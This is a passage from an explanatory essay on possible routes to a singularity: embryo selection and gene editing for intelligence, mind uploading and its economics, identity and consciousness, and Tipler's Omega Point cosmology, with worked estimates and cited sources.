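Genetic methods would change the brain itself. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. A laboratory can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants on a trait. Embryo selection for intelligence means implanting the embryo with the highest score for IQ.

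The expected gain depends on how many embryos there are and how good the score is. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score accounts for a fraction r² of the variation in IQ among people in general, only about half of that variation occurs between siblings. The best of several embryos then beats the average one by

gain = 15 × √(r²/2) × m

where m is the number of standard deviations by which the highest of several random draws typically exceeds the mean. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

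Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, made the first well-known estimate of the IQ gain from embryo selection. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about their figures, they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among sibling embryos, so choosing the best of ten gains 11.5 points. In the formula, these figures correspond to a score that accounts for half of all variation in IQ. No such score has yet been developed.

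Later estimates mostly differ in the value of r². *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, put the ceiling at 33 percent, based on studies of DNA similarity between unrelated people. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* uses a ceiling of 14 percent, from a large study of siblings, and gives 4.9 percent for the score actually available. Sibling studies give lower figures for IQ because they exclude differences between families, such as wealth, that are correlated with a child's genes but not caused by them.

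| Score | r² | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 points |
| Ceiling from unrelated people | 33% | 9 points |
| Ceiling from siblings | 14% | 6 points |
| Score available in 2022 | 4.9% | 3.6 points |

The last gain is calculated from the formula. Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that Shai Carmi and colleagues found a similar gain, three points, by simulating the embryos of real and imaginary couples. The sibling study's ceiling of six points is smaller than the average difference of eight points between two tests of the same person a month apart.

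Adding more embryos increases the gain surprisingly little. *How to Make Superbabies*, whose authors are enthusiastic about genetic enhancement, gives gains of 2 IQ points from two embryos, 6 from ten, 10.5 from a hundred and 11.5 from two hundred. By these figures, it would take two hundred embryos to achieve the gain Shulman and Bostrom expected from ten. An IVF patient typically has about five, some of which are lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, allowing for such losses in two groups of real patients reduced a gain of about three points to 0.39 in one group and 0.68 in the other.

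Companies are selling the service anyway. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the lowest and highest embryos, the gain over an average embryo is about half that, or seven points. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that a competitor, Herasight, claims a gain of six to nine points from its own predictor and accuses Nucleus of misleading customers. Both companies' figures are at or above the sibling-based ceiling, so either that ceiling is too low or the companies are promising too much.

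Professional bodies lean towards the second view. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that they have called the promise of smarter children premature and reckless, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* finds that fertility clinics do not offer such screening as standard care. Nobody can settle the matter by testing the children yet, because the first baby selected with a polygenic score was born in mid-2020 and is about six.

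### Twenty-five years a round

If the optimists are right and every couple uses IVF, embryo selection would add six IQ points per generation. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, as *SRG 4* notes, probably in part because of better nutrition and schooling. That is 7.5 points per 25-year generation, without embryo selection. Psychologists dispute how much of the rise was a real gain in intelligence, but the rise in scores was at least as large as the one embryo selection would bring, and it did not produce posthumans.

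Gains from selection could accumulate over many generations, so the argument for an intelligence explosion seems to apply to people too. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, a reader replaced "machine" with "person" in Good's argument, so that an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, and so on. The reasoning is about as good as the original, but each round takes much longer. A research team that takes six months to build each new AI, 10 percent more capable than the last, completes 50 rounds in 25 years and ends with an AI 117 times as capable as the one it started with. In the same time, human parents complete one round. Cleverer children might find better methods, but they would still need two decades or more to grow up. This fixed minimum for every round rules out a finite-time singularity, as does the time needed to build chip factories.

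Iterated embryo selection is a proposal to shorten the rounds. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom thought that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years, but that this technique could enable very large changes. If each round took six months, ten rounds would take five years instead of 250. At six points a round, they would add 60 points, as long as the useful variation did not run out. To avoid inbreeding, the scientists would need many donors, so the children would be less closely related to the couple who raised them.

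Nobody has yet produced a human baby from eggs or sperm made this way. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a median forecast of 2033 for the first. If ten rounds of selection began that year, the first enhanced child would be born around 2039 and turn 25 around 2064.

### Editing genes, and Pearce's biointelligence explosion

Selection can only choose among the gene combinations that the parents produce, whereas editing could change any gene directly. *Embryo editing*, a set of notes using older data, estimates that changing the single variant most strongly linked to intelligence would add about half a point, roughly as much as selection adds in total after IVF losses. At that rate, 15 points would take about thirty edits, and more in practice because most variants have smaller effects. Geneticists often don't know which of several neighbouring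 variants causes an effect, and every edit risks damaging something else.

In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A court later sent him to prison. No one has shown that editing made any person more intelligent. In *Optimized Offspring*, D'Agostino (2026) argues that embryo editing tightens the feedback loop between cultural and biological evolution. It does, but each cycle still takes a generation.

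David Pearce, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, accepts this in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. He thinks the gains from changing embryos would build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which would be momentous but "not a BioSingularity". He puts his hopes in adults who edit their own genes. A "biohacker" would make herself a little cleverer, use her improved mind and better software to design the next edit, and repeat this feedback loop without waiting for the next generation.

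Pearce acknowledges that this would be hard. Mice with extra copies of the NR2B gene learned faster, but they also seemed to feel more pain. He imagines a person correcting this by altering a second gene to dull pain, but concedes that there would soon be many more things to consider. He adds that proper trials would take decades and that ethics committees would reject most of them, so he expects biohackers to go ahead without trials.

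This removes the feedback that the loop depends on. If a person's scores differ by eight points on average between two sittings, she would need to take about 1,600 tests before an edit and as many after it to be reasonably confident of detecting a half-point gain, even if practice had no effect. Pearce answers that computers will simulate the edits first. By then, though, the software would model the brain better than the brain's owner understands it, and most of the intelligence explosion would be taking place in the software.

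Doctors can already treat some genetic diseases by editing patients' genes. In 2023 regulators approved a sickle cell treatment that edits blood-forming cells outside the body, and in 2025 doctors treated a baby with an edit designed for his rare liver disorder. In both cases they knew which gene caused the disease and could reach the right cells. But thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, and many of them may act while the brain is forming, so editing them in an adult might not help.

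### When more intelligence becomes a different kind

Bostrom imagines a gradual change. At first your knee stops hurting, difficult books begin to make sense, and your friends find you better company. All of this lies within the present human range. On your 170th birthday, you are playing games that use new faculties and speaking a language for thoughts that unaugmented humans could not have. He does not say when you became posthuman, and "greatly exceeding" the present human range is not an exact threshold.

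IQ gives a rough idea of how far selection would have to go. If scores followed the usual bell curve all the way out, the cleverest of 8.3 billion people would score about 195. Starting from the average and gaining six points a round, selection would take sixteen rounds to reach that score, and Bostrom's definition requires much more than matching the human maximum. But IQ only ranks people against one another, so a score of 250 would be meaningless and could not show whether the person was a different kind of thinker.

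A better test is whether people without the enhancement can understand the results once someone explains them. Einstein took years to find general relativity, but physics students now learn it in a term or two, so his mind differed from theirs only in degree. Vinge's dog differs from them in kind, because it could not learn the theory even in a thousand years. By this test, a mind could far exceed any human's in speed and memory and still not differ in kind. The test also explains why nobody would notice the change to a different kind of mind. Each generation might understand its parents perfectly and its children fairly well, while people ten generations apart had almost nothing to say to each other. Evolution has produced differences in kind in the same gradual way, without any animal belonging to a different species from its mother.

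Whether such a change would be a singularity depends on how much of the word's other meanings one wants to keep. It would satisfy the bare definition, because humans would have become a different kind of being, but it would fit little else that the word means. Ten generations take 200 to 300 years, and at 3 percent growth a year the world economy would become more than a thousand times larger in 250 years, so changes from other sources would probably overwhelm this one. People would also have decades to get to know each new generation before it took charge, so the future would hardly be opaque to them. Pearce seems right not to call this a singularity, and most people who talk about a Transcension evidently picture something that could happen to them.

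### Enhancement as a way to keep up with AI

Some people want enhanced humans mainly because they fear AI. If future machines are too clever for us to control, cleverer people might be better at controlling them, or at least at designing them. *Biological superintelligence a solution to AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a neglected approach that requires enhanced minds to arrive before general AI. It also expresses the hope that AI below that level could speed up the biological work.

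Even if such enhancements arrived in time, they might not help. In *New Paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought iterated embryo selection might be the only form of amplification, apart from copying brains, strong enough to change the odds of safe AI much, but it could not tell whether the odds would improve or worsen. Smarter people may be wiser and more careful. But work on making AI powerful is easier to divide among many researchers than work on making it safe, so having more brilliant people might speed up the former more.

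Timing is a more serious problem. An embryo chosen this month would be born in 2027 and turn 25 in 2052. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, when the child would be about three. Even in 2040, Erdil's median date for full automation, the child would be no older than 13. AI might help biologists make better embryos, but the children would still have to grow up. The plan could work only if AI progress stalled or governments held it back for decades, and Vinge doubted that governments could.

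Drugs, implants and gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait if they worked well enough, but none has come close. Kurzweil's merger is the most ambitious of these. If a person's intelligence grows a billionfold while the brain stays much as it is, the brain supplies about a billionth of the total. The rest comes from the machine part, which could keep up with AI because it would itself be AI. People who want the human mind itself to run at a computer's speed would have to move it out of the brain.

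## Mind uploading

Mind uploading would move a mind to a computer by copying the brain. The computer model of a particular brain is called a whole-brain emulation, and the mind running on it is called an upload. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected a sharp transition to begin on the day making uploads became profitable. This transition is the uploading version of the singularity.

Designing an AI from scratch requires finding a method that produces intelligence, while uploading requires knowing how the brain's small parts work and connect, but not why the whole arrangement is intelligent. Hanson compares uploading to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding the program if she knows the language. This contrast with AI has become less sharp since engineers began to train networks they don't understand. Unlike posthuman modification,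 uploading need not change the original body. An upload would start with the abilities, memories and faults of the person it came from.

Copying a brain is also different from imitating its owner. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. The report calls such a model a simulation because it matches only the outputs. An emulation reproduces the internal processes that cause the outputs, so it would either find the memory or report that it had none.

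### From a brain to a program

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up a roadmap after a workshop in Oxford. It comes down to five steps:

1. Preserve the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically so that its fine structure does not decay.
2. Scan it. A machine cuts the brain into very thin slices and images each one with an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 by 5 nanometres in slices 50 nanometres thick.
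3. Trace the cells. Software follows each fibre from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. It also has to work out what type each neuron is and how strongly each synapse acts.
4. Build the model. Programmers combine this inventory with equations for how each part changes from one moment to the next.
5. Run it on a computer, connected to a simulated or robotic body. Hanson thought that an upload with no connection to the world would probably go mad.

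The plan depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, the exact events make no difference to what happens on larger scales. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing what it does with its bits, without simulating the currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict their large movements without simulating the small ones. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this way, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. However, an emulation would only have to stay within the range of behaviour that noise already produces in a real brain, rather than predict exactly what the person would have done.

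Nobody knew at what level the separation occurs, so the roadmap lists eleven levels of detail and estimates the computing power that a human brain would need at most of them. The last column of this selection shows when $1 million would buy enough processing power, first if prices followed the trend for supercomputers and then if they followed the slower one for ordinary computers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) | Affordable in |
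|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 10,000 | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | The same, plus about 100 chemicals | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 2044 or 2087 |
| 8 | The same, plus proteins and their states | 10²⁷ | 100 million | 2052 or 2100 |
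| 10 | Every molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2111 or 2201 |

The processing figures come from multiplication. At level 6, for example, the model divides the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 chemicals in each, and updates each of these quantities 10,000 times a second, using 1,000 operations per update, which makes 10²⁵ operations a second. (The factors given for level 4 seem to multiply out to 10¹⁹, but a factor of ten moves the dates by only four to six years.) Most people at the workshop expected a level between 4 and 6 to be enough, but two thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first.

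The slower of the two price trends has turned out to be about right. On that trend, a project with $1 billion to spend would reach level 4 in 2023, compared with 2008 on the faster trend. Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee that cost roughly $600 million, became the first to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard benchmark in 2022. On the slower trend, a billion-dollar project would reach level 5 around 2049 and level 6 around 2068. AI chips do lower-precision arithmetic much more cheaply, which might bring these dates forward, but Zanichelli and colleagues consider processing power a smaller obstacle for mammal brains than memory and the speed of moving data between chips.

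Researchers have run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. No synapse-level map of a human brain exists, so they had to estimate the model's connections from coarse data, and the model is not a copy of any particular person's brain.

### From worm to fly

The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Nearly forty years later, models of the worm could crawl in a realistic zigzag, but none reproduced everything it does, including learning which smells go with food. This is partly because a wiring diagram does not show how signals actually travel. One team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and recorded the responses for 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from what the diagram predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. This is discouraging for uploading,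 since the roadmap's scan shows structure very well but chemistry poorly.

Research on the adult fruit fly provides better evidence for the value of wiring diagrams. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete diagram of a female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the cells, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced it for Google, one of the partners, in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*.

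Philip Shiu and colleagues turned most of the female map into a working model, also in 2024. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. The researchers set this constant so that strong stimulation of the fly's sugar sensors drove a feeding muscle's neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum rate. They tested the model against experiments on feeding and grooming, and 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. This is impressive for a model with only one adjustable number, though the account comes from Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu. But the model assumes that neurons are silent until stimulated and leaves out direct electrical connections and most chemical signalling, and the predictions concerned two circuits that were already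 well understood.

The model also had no body. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems gave a body to a model of the same type, and the virtual fly walked and groomed its antennae, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The article reports that the fly's behaviour was 91 percent accurate, but this appears to be the score of the bodiless 2024 model. The virtual fly cannot form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its synapses.

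Realistic walking is weak evidence that a model works like a brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and his colleagues connected the wiring diagram of a worm, which has no legs, to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated body walked very much like a fly. The map of the male fly's wiring prompted similar stunts, with virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the projects whose code he could find did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The virtual fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had learned one track and made little use of what it saw.

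Comparing the activity inside the model with the activity inside a real animal is more informative. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* ("Scientists use a brain map to predict a virtual fly's movements"; Xu, 2026) describes a model that does well by this standard. Researchers at the Janelia campus in Virginia linked each of a virtual fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that control it. When they prompted the fly to walk left or right, the neurons that carry commands down from the brain showed patterns like those in living flies. Activating these neurons during a forward walk made the fly turn. This is a step towards emulation in the strict sense, though only for walking.

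Sandberg and Bostrom proposed the much harder test of training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. They wrote in 2008 that nothing seemed to prevent an attempt to emulate an invertebrate, but as of 2026 nobody has passed this test with a fly.

### How far it is to a human brain

In mammals, researchers have mapped only small samples of the brain. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of its brain. The researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. Software found 523 million synapses in the images, but by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the neurons' long output fibres. A similar sample of human cortex, surgically removed from a patient with epilepsy, is about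 0.00007 percent of a human brain.

| Sample | Published | Neurons | A human brain has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 300 | 290 million times as many |
| Fly, whole brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 620,000 times as many |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of cortex | 2025 | about 120,000 | 720,000 times as many |
| Human, 1 mm³ of cortex | 2024 | about 16,000 | 5 million times as many |

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping one neuron cost $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more, because human neurons are much larger. Another fall of the same size would cut the cost to about $50 billion, but the first took about forty years. People checking the human sample needed over three and a half hours for each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about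 150 million years of full-time work, so AI would have to do nearly all of it. AI has already caused much of the fall in cost, and more AI would most obviously help with this part of the problem.

A complete map would still not show how strongly each part acts. To measure this, researchers record living neurons. In mice, they can record about a million at once, just over 1 percent of the brain. Light scatters in the tissue, so they cannot see individual cells much more than a millimetre deep. To emulate a human brain, researchers would therefore have to infer the behaviour of nearly every neuron from its structure and chemistry. Zanichelli and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

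### What copying does to wages

Hanson's essay assumes that AI turns out to be harder than uploading. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having a double. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would know all the law she knows and could start work at once. She agrees if she thinks the copy would earn enough for a life worth living, even if it has to borrow money for its own hardware.

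Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 an hour, a computer able to run an upload rents for $20 an hour, and the copies of one uploaded lawyer each want another $5 an hour to live on. Each copy would have $75 an hour to spare, so lenders would finance more copies until the wage fell to about $25. If the price of hardware halved, the wage would fall to $15. Most lawyers may refuse to be copied, but their pay would still fall if a few agreed and didn't conspire to keep wages up. A large share of all contract lawyers would soon be copies of the same lawyer. Copies can also retrain, so the same would happen in other professions.

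Copying would also change what uploads want. Those who accept the lowest pay, and who value life even when it is hard or short, would win the work and multiply. Hanson expected them to give up every luxury that did not make them more productive, but not to become as poor as possible, because an upload too poor to work well could not compete.

Total wealth would grow faster, as in Hanson's later model of machine labour, because factories could make workers as quickly as they make computers. Here too, ordinary humans would depend on what they owned, and shares in firms that lent money to uploads would do especially well. To help people who owned nothing, Hanson preferred taxing uploads to banning them, because a ban in one country would only leave uploading to other countries.

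### A thousand years in one

Uploads could also run at different speeds. An upload that runs 1,000 times as fast as a brain would experience a year every 8 hours and 46 minutes. It would wait 83 minutes for a human colleague to ask a five-second question, and 19 years for a week-long laboratory experiment to finish. Savings that earn 5 percent per calendar year would earn about 0.005 percent per year as the upload experiences it.

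This upload needs 1,000 times the computing power, or 10²¹ operations per second at level 4. The same computers could run 1,000 copies at normal speed, and either way they would do 1,000 years of work. The single fast mind does better when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof. But it also has to live through 1,000 years, and Hanson suspected that an upload might go mad or stop learning after a few hundred or a few thousand. Its employer could then go back to a copy saved in its prime, but that copy would remember nothing that happened since.

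Hanson's economic predictions assume that uploads will arrive before human-level AI, which now looks very unlikely. AI already does a good deal of skilled work, while the virtual fly cannot remember anything. Hanson thought the era of uploads would end once human-level AI ran on hardware of similar cost. If AI can draft a contract for a few cents' worth of computing, nobody will rent a supercomputer to run an uploaded lawyer. Wages might still collapse as he described, since AI is at least as easy to copy, but uploads would not be the cause. People would then want to be uploaded mainly to go on living.

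### Whether the upload would be you

Chalmers took up this question in the same paper as his argument for an intelligence explosion. He distinguished three ways of uploading a person, whom he called Dave. In destructive uploading, technicians slice up and scan Dave's brain, and a computer runs the copy, DigiDave. In non-destructive uploading, a harmless scanner reads the brain, so Dave and DigiDave both exist afterwards. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn what each of Dave's neurons does and replace the neurons a few at a time.

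The argument against survival starts from the non-destructive case:

1. After non-destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave, because Dave is still there in his old body.
2. DigiDave is exactly the same after destructive uploading, and destroying the original cannot turn a copy into Dave.
3. So Dave does not survive destructive uploading.

The second step is less secure than it looks, because whether a person survives may depend on whether anyone else has a claim to be that person. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a case in which surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. If only one half survived the operation, most of us would say that the person had survived with it. If both halves survived, two people would have equal claims to be the original, but they could not both be the original because they are different people. So whether one of them is the original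 seems to depend on whether the other half survived. Similarly, DigiDave might be Dave in the destructive case because no one else is left with a claim to be Dave.

The argument for survival starts from gradual uploading. Suppose the devices replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month. He goes on working, talking and remembering throughout, and it is hard to believe that any one month's replacement kills him. If he is the same person each month as he was the month before, he is still Dave after a hundred months, when no brain tissue is left. If Dave survives replacement over a hundred months, he should also survive it over a hundred hours or seconds, and replacement that fast is hardly different from destructive uploading.

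A critic can compare this to removing a heap of sand grain by grain. No single grain makes the difference, but eventually the heap is gone. The comparison works if survival is a matter of degree, so that Dave is a little less himself each month. If he must either survive or not, then he ceases to exist in one particular month, although nobody notices any change, including the person who wakes up in his bed. This is possible, but strange to believe.

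The two arguments give opposite answers for destructive uploading, so at least one is wrong. Parfit argued that identity is not what matters. In his view, if someone in the future has Dave's memories and character, caused in the right way by Dave's, then Dave has what he should care about, and there is no deeper fact about whether that person is "really" him. Chalmers leaned more toward thinking there is a further fact, though he had no settled view. He wrote that he would be happy to upload if the alternative was an ever slower life in a biological body, as long as he could do it gradually.

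The roadmap's method is destructive scanning, the type of uploading that engineers are closest to and the one in which survival is most doubtful. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that scanning a living brain without harming it would be much harder than slicing a dead one. Replacing 86 billion neurons one by one is even further off.

### Whether it would feel anything

If DigiDave has no experiences, then Dave has not survived in any way he would care about. But DigiDave could be conscious and still be a different person from Dave, as an identical twin would be, so showing that DigiDave is conscious is not enough to show that Dave has survived.

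Chalmers's argument for consciousness also uses gradual replacement. In his example, Dave looks at a red apple while the devices replace his neurons. His behaviour never changes, because each device does exactly what its neuron did. If his consciousness disappears during the process, it does so either suddenly or by degrees. A sudden disappearance would mean that replacing one tiny part ends all of his conscious experience. If it fades by degrees, there is a stage at which Dave sees only a faint pink but sincerely insists that the apple looks bright red, even though he is rational and his judgement is sound. Chalmers finds both possibilities very implausible and concludes that the experience stays the same to the end.

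Searle rejected this conclusion. He pointed out that a computer model of a storm makes nothing wet, and he saw no reason why a computer model of a brain should produce a mind. He thought it possible that Dave's experience would shrink to nothing while his voice went on describing the apple. Another objection comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects inside a system, not on the program it runs. If the theory is right, an ordinary computer running a perfect emulation would have almost no consciousness, but a network of artificial neurons, physically connected like the real ones, might have as much as Dave. The replacement argument is most convincing for such a network, because the devices sit where the neurons sat. Defenders of uploading usually have in mind a program on a conventional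 computer, and the argument needs a further step to cover that case.

Asking an upload whether it feels would not settle the question. As Hanson points out, a good copy must act just as if it feels, since that is how the original acts.

### Work and survival

An employer doesn't need to know whether uploads are conscious or are the same people as their originals. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that can do a human job from one that has experiences like the original's, and from one that the original could rationally regard as a continuation of himself. They think the first requires no strong metaphysical assumptions. Even if the contract lawyer's copies are unconscious, they still draft contracts, ask for their $5 and turn down jobs that pay less, because she would, so the wage still falls to $25. What people believe about uploads could make some difference. If courts decided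 that uploads were property, for instance, the owners might keep the $5 and the wage would fall to $20, the cost of the hardware.

Someone who hopes to live on as an upload needs the upload to be conscious and to be the same person. Suppose she thinks it 80 percent likely that her upload would be conscious and, if it is, 50 percent likely that it would be her. Her chance of surviving a technically perfect scan is then 40 percent. Taking that chance might be reasonable if she were dying but would be foolish if she were healthy. Tipler's resurrection by simulation would have to meet the same two conditions.

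She could not learn much from people who had already uploaded. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who are relaxed about ending a copy and consider it no worse than forgetting a party because they drank too much. People who regard a copy as themselves would upload early and copy themselves often. After a few rounds of copying, nearly every upload would sincerely report that uploading is safe, whether or not anyone had survived it.

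## Tipler's Omega Point

In Frank Tipler's theory, people also live inside a computer, but the computer is the whole universe in the last moments of its collapse. Of the five meanings of "singularity", only this one matches the word's use in physics. A collapsing universe would end in a singularity, a state of zero size and infinite density. Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argues that life will survive until that moment, process an infinite amount of information, and bring back everyone who has died.

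### From Teilhard to Tipler

The name comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who died in 1955. He thought evolution had covered the Earth with a layer of thought, the noosphere, and that contact between minds would unify this layer until it converged on a final point, Omega, which he identified with Christ. His idea depended on crowding, because people on a finite globe can't keep spreading out, so they have to come together. Tipler kept the name and the convergence, but in his theory life has to leave the Earth and take over the universe.

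John Barrow and Tipler took the first step in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986). They proposed that intelligent information processing must come into existence in the universe and, once it has, will never die out. Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, defines a living being as anything that codes information which natural selection preserves, and a person as a computer program that can pass the Turing test. Life continues for ever if it meets three conditions:

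1. Information processing goes on along at least one path through space and time until the end of the universe.
2. The total amount of information processed in the region that can communicate with that path is infinite.
3. The amount of information stored there can grow without limit.

The third condition rules out endless repetition. A computer with a fixed memory has a finite number of states, so if it ran forever it would eventually have to repeat its thoughts.

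Tipler expected readers to be appalled by the idea of spending eternity as data, and he agreed that endlessly playing with a computer would be horrid. He answered that listening to music, raising children and falling in love are also information processing at the level of physics, and that this does not make them cold experiences.

At this stage Tipler was assuming that life could last for ever and working out what the universe would have to be like. His bestseller *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) rests on the same assumption. Birtel (1995), a mathematician at Tulane, quotes the book's "Omega Point boundary condition" in a sympathetic essay, *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory*. The condition admits only universes whose histories end in an Omega Point with life continuing all the way. Birtel acknowledges that this simply assumes that life goes on for ever, which Tipler later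 tried to prove.

### Six steps to an immortal universe

The proof takes up one paragraph of a 2001 paper by Tipler, *The Ultimate Future of the Universe, Black Hole Event Horizon Topologies, Holography*, and Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, explains it in plainer words. It goes like this:

1. Quantum evolution never destroys information. The complete state of the universe at one time fixes its state at every other time, a property that physicists call unitarity.
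2. Black holes slowly evaporate, as Stephen Hawking showed, and one that evaporated completely would destroy the information inside it.
3. So the universe must end before any black hole has evaporated, which means that it must stop expanding and collapse.
4. If the collapse had event horizons, which cut regions of the universe off from each other, a limit called the Bekenstein bound would force the entropy of the universe down to zero. The second law of thermodynamics says that entropy never decreases. So there are no event horizons.
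5. A collapse without event horizons is infinitely improbable unless life steers it.
6. So life must survive to the very end. Steering the collapse takes infinitely many adjustments, so life must also process an infinite amount of information.

The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits how much information a region can hold. Tipler, in *Genesis*, gives it as

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

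where I is the information in bits, E is the energy inside a sphere of radius R, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For a person of 100 kilograms inside a sphere one metre in radius, the limit is about 2.6 × 10⁴⁵ bits. For a hydrogen atom it is about 4 million bits, and for a proton only 44. Real objects hold far less.

A sphere can't hold unlimited energy, because with too much of it the contents become a black hole. The most energy that fits is proportional to R, and putting this into the formula gives

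I ≤ πR² / (L² ln 2)

where L is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Tipler applies this second version to a collapse with horizons. Each time R halves, the limit falls to a quarter, and it reaches zero at the singularity. Entropy measures the information needed to specify a system's exact microscopic state, so it would have to fall to zero as well.

If there are no horizons, Tipler applies the first version to the universe as a whole, and the limit can then rise. A lopsided collapse raises it because the effective energy of the distortion in space grows about eightfold each time R halves, so the limit grows about fourfold. Radiation alone would not raise the limit, because its energy only doubles when R halves, which leaves ER unchanged.

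Tipler also needs this energy to power life. In a closed universe, one that curves back on itself like the surface of a ball, he takes the total energy to be zero, with the positive energy of matter and radiation balancing the negative energy of gravity. As the universe shrinks, its gravitational energy becomes more negative without limit, so the positive energy must grow to match. Life could tap some of it because the collapse is lopsided. Radiation is hotter from a direction in which space is shrinking faster, and an engine can run on the difference in temperature.

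The fifth step resembles keeping a pencil balanced on its point by constantly making small corrections. The collapse of a closed universe is chaotic, and Tipler cites work by the mathematician James Yorke on how small, well-timed nudges can bring a chaotic system into a state it would almost never reach by itself. In Tipler's picture, life nudges the collapse so that light can travel all the way around the universe in one direction, then in another, and so on infinitely many times.

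This step shows at most that an Omega Point would need life, not that life will be there. Nothing in the laws of physics stops an asteroid from killing everyone, and if one did, few physicists would conclude that quantum mechanics had become inconsistent. When a proof from accepted laws reaches an infinitely improbable conclusion, it is natural to suspect one of the premises.

Tipler replies that survival is one of the goals of the universe. Because of unitarity, the final state determines all the earlier ones just as they determine it, so he thinks we may explain the present by the end as well as by the beginning. But the mathematics also works backwards from a final state without life, so unitarity gives no reason to choose a final state with life.

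### How infinite experience fits into a finite time

The collapse of Tipler's universe takes a finite time by ordinary clocks. To have infinitely many experiences before it ends, a mind must think faster and faster, and its speed must increase quickly enough. Let T be the moment of the singularity and t the present time, so T − t is the time left. If thoughts come at a rate proportional to 1/(T − t), their total number grows without limit before T. If the rate is proportional to 1/√(T − t), the total is finite, although the rate also becomes infinite at T.

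Suppose two minds have one year left, and each experiences 1,000 years during the first six months. At the first rate, a mind experiences another 1,000 years in the next three months, and another 1,000 each time the remaining time halves again. At the second rate, each halving brings only about 71 percent as much experience as the one before.

| Time left | Total experience, rate 1/(T − t) | Total experience, rate 1/√(T − t) |
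|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 9 hours | 10,000 years | 3,307 years |
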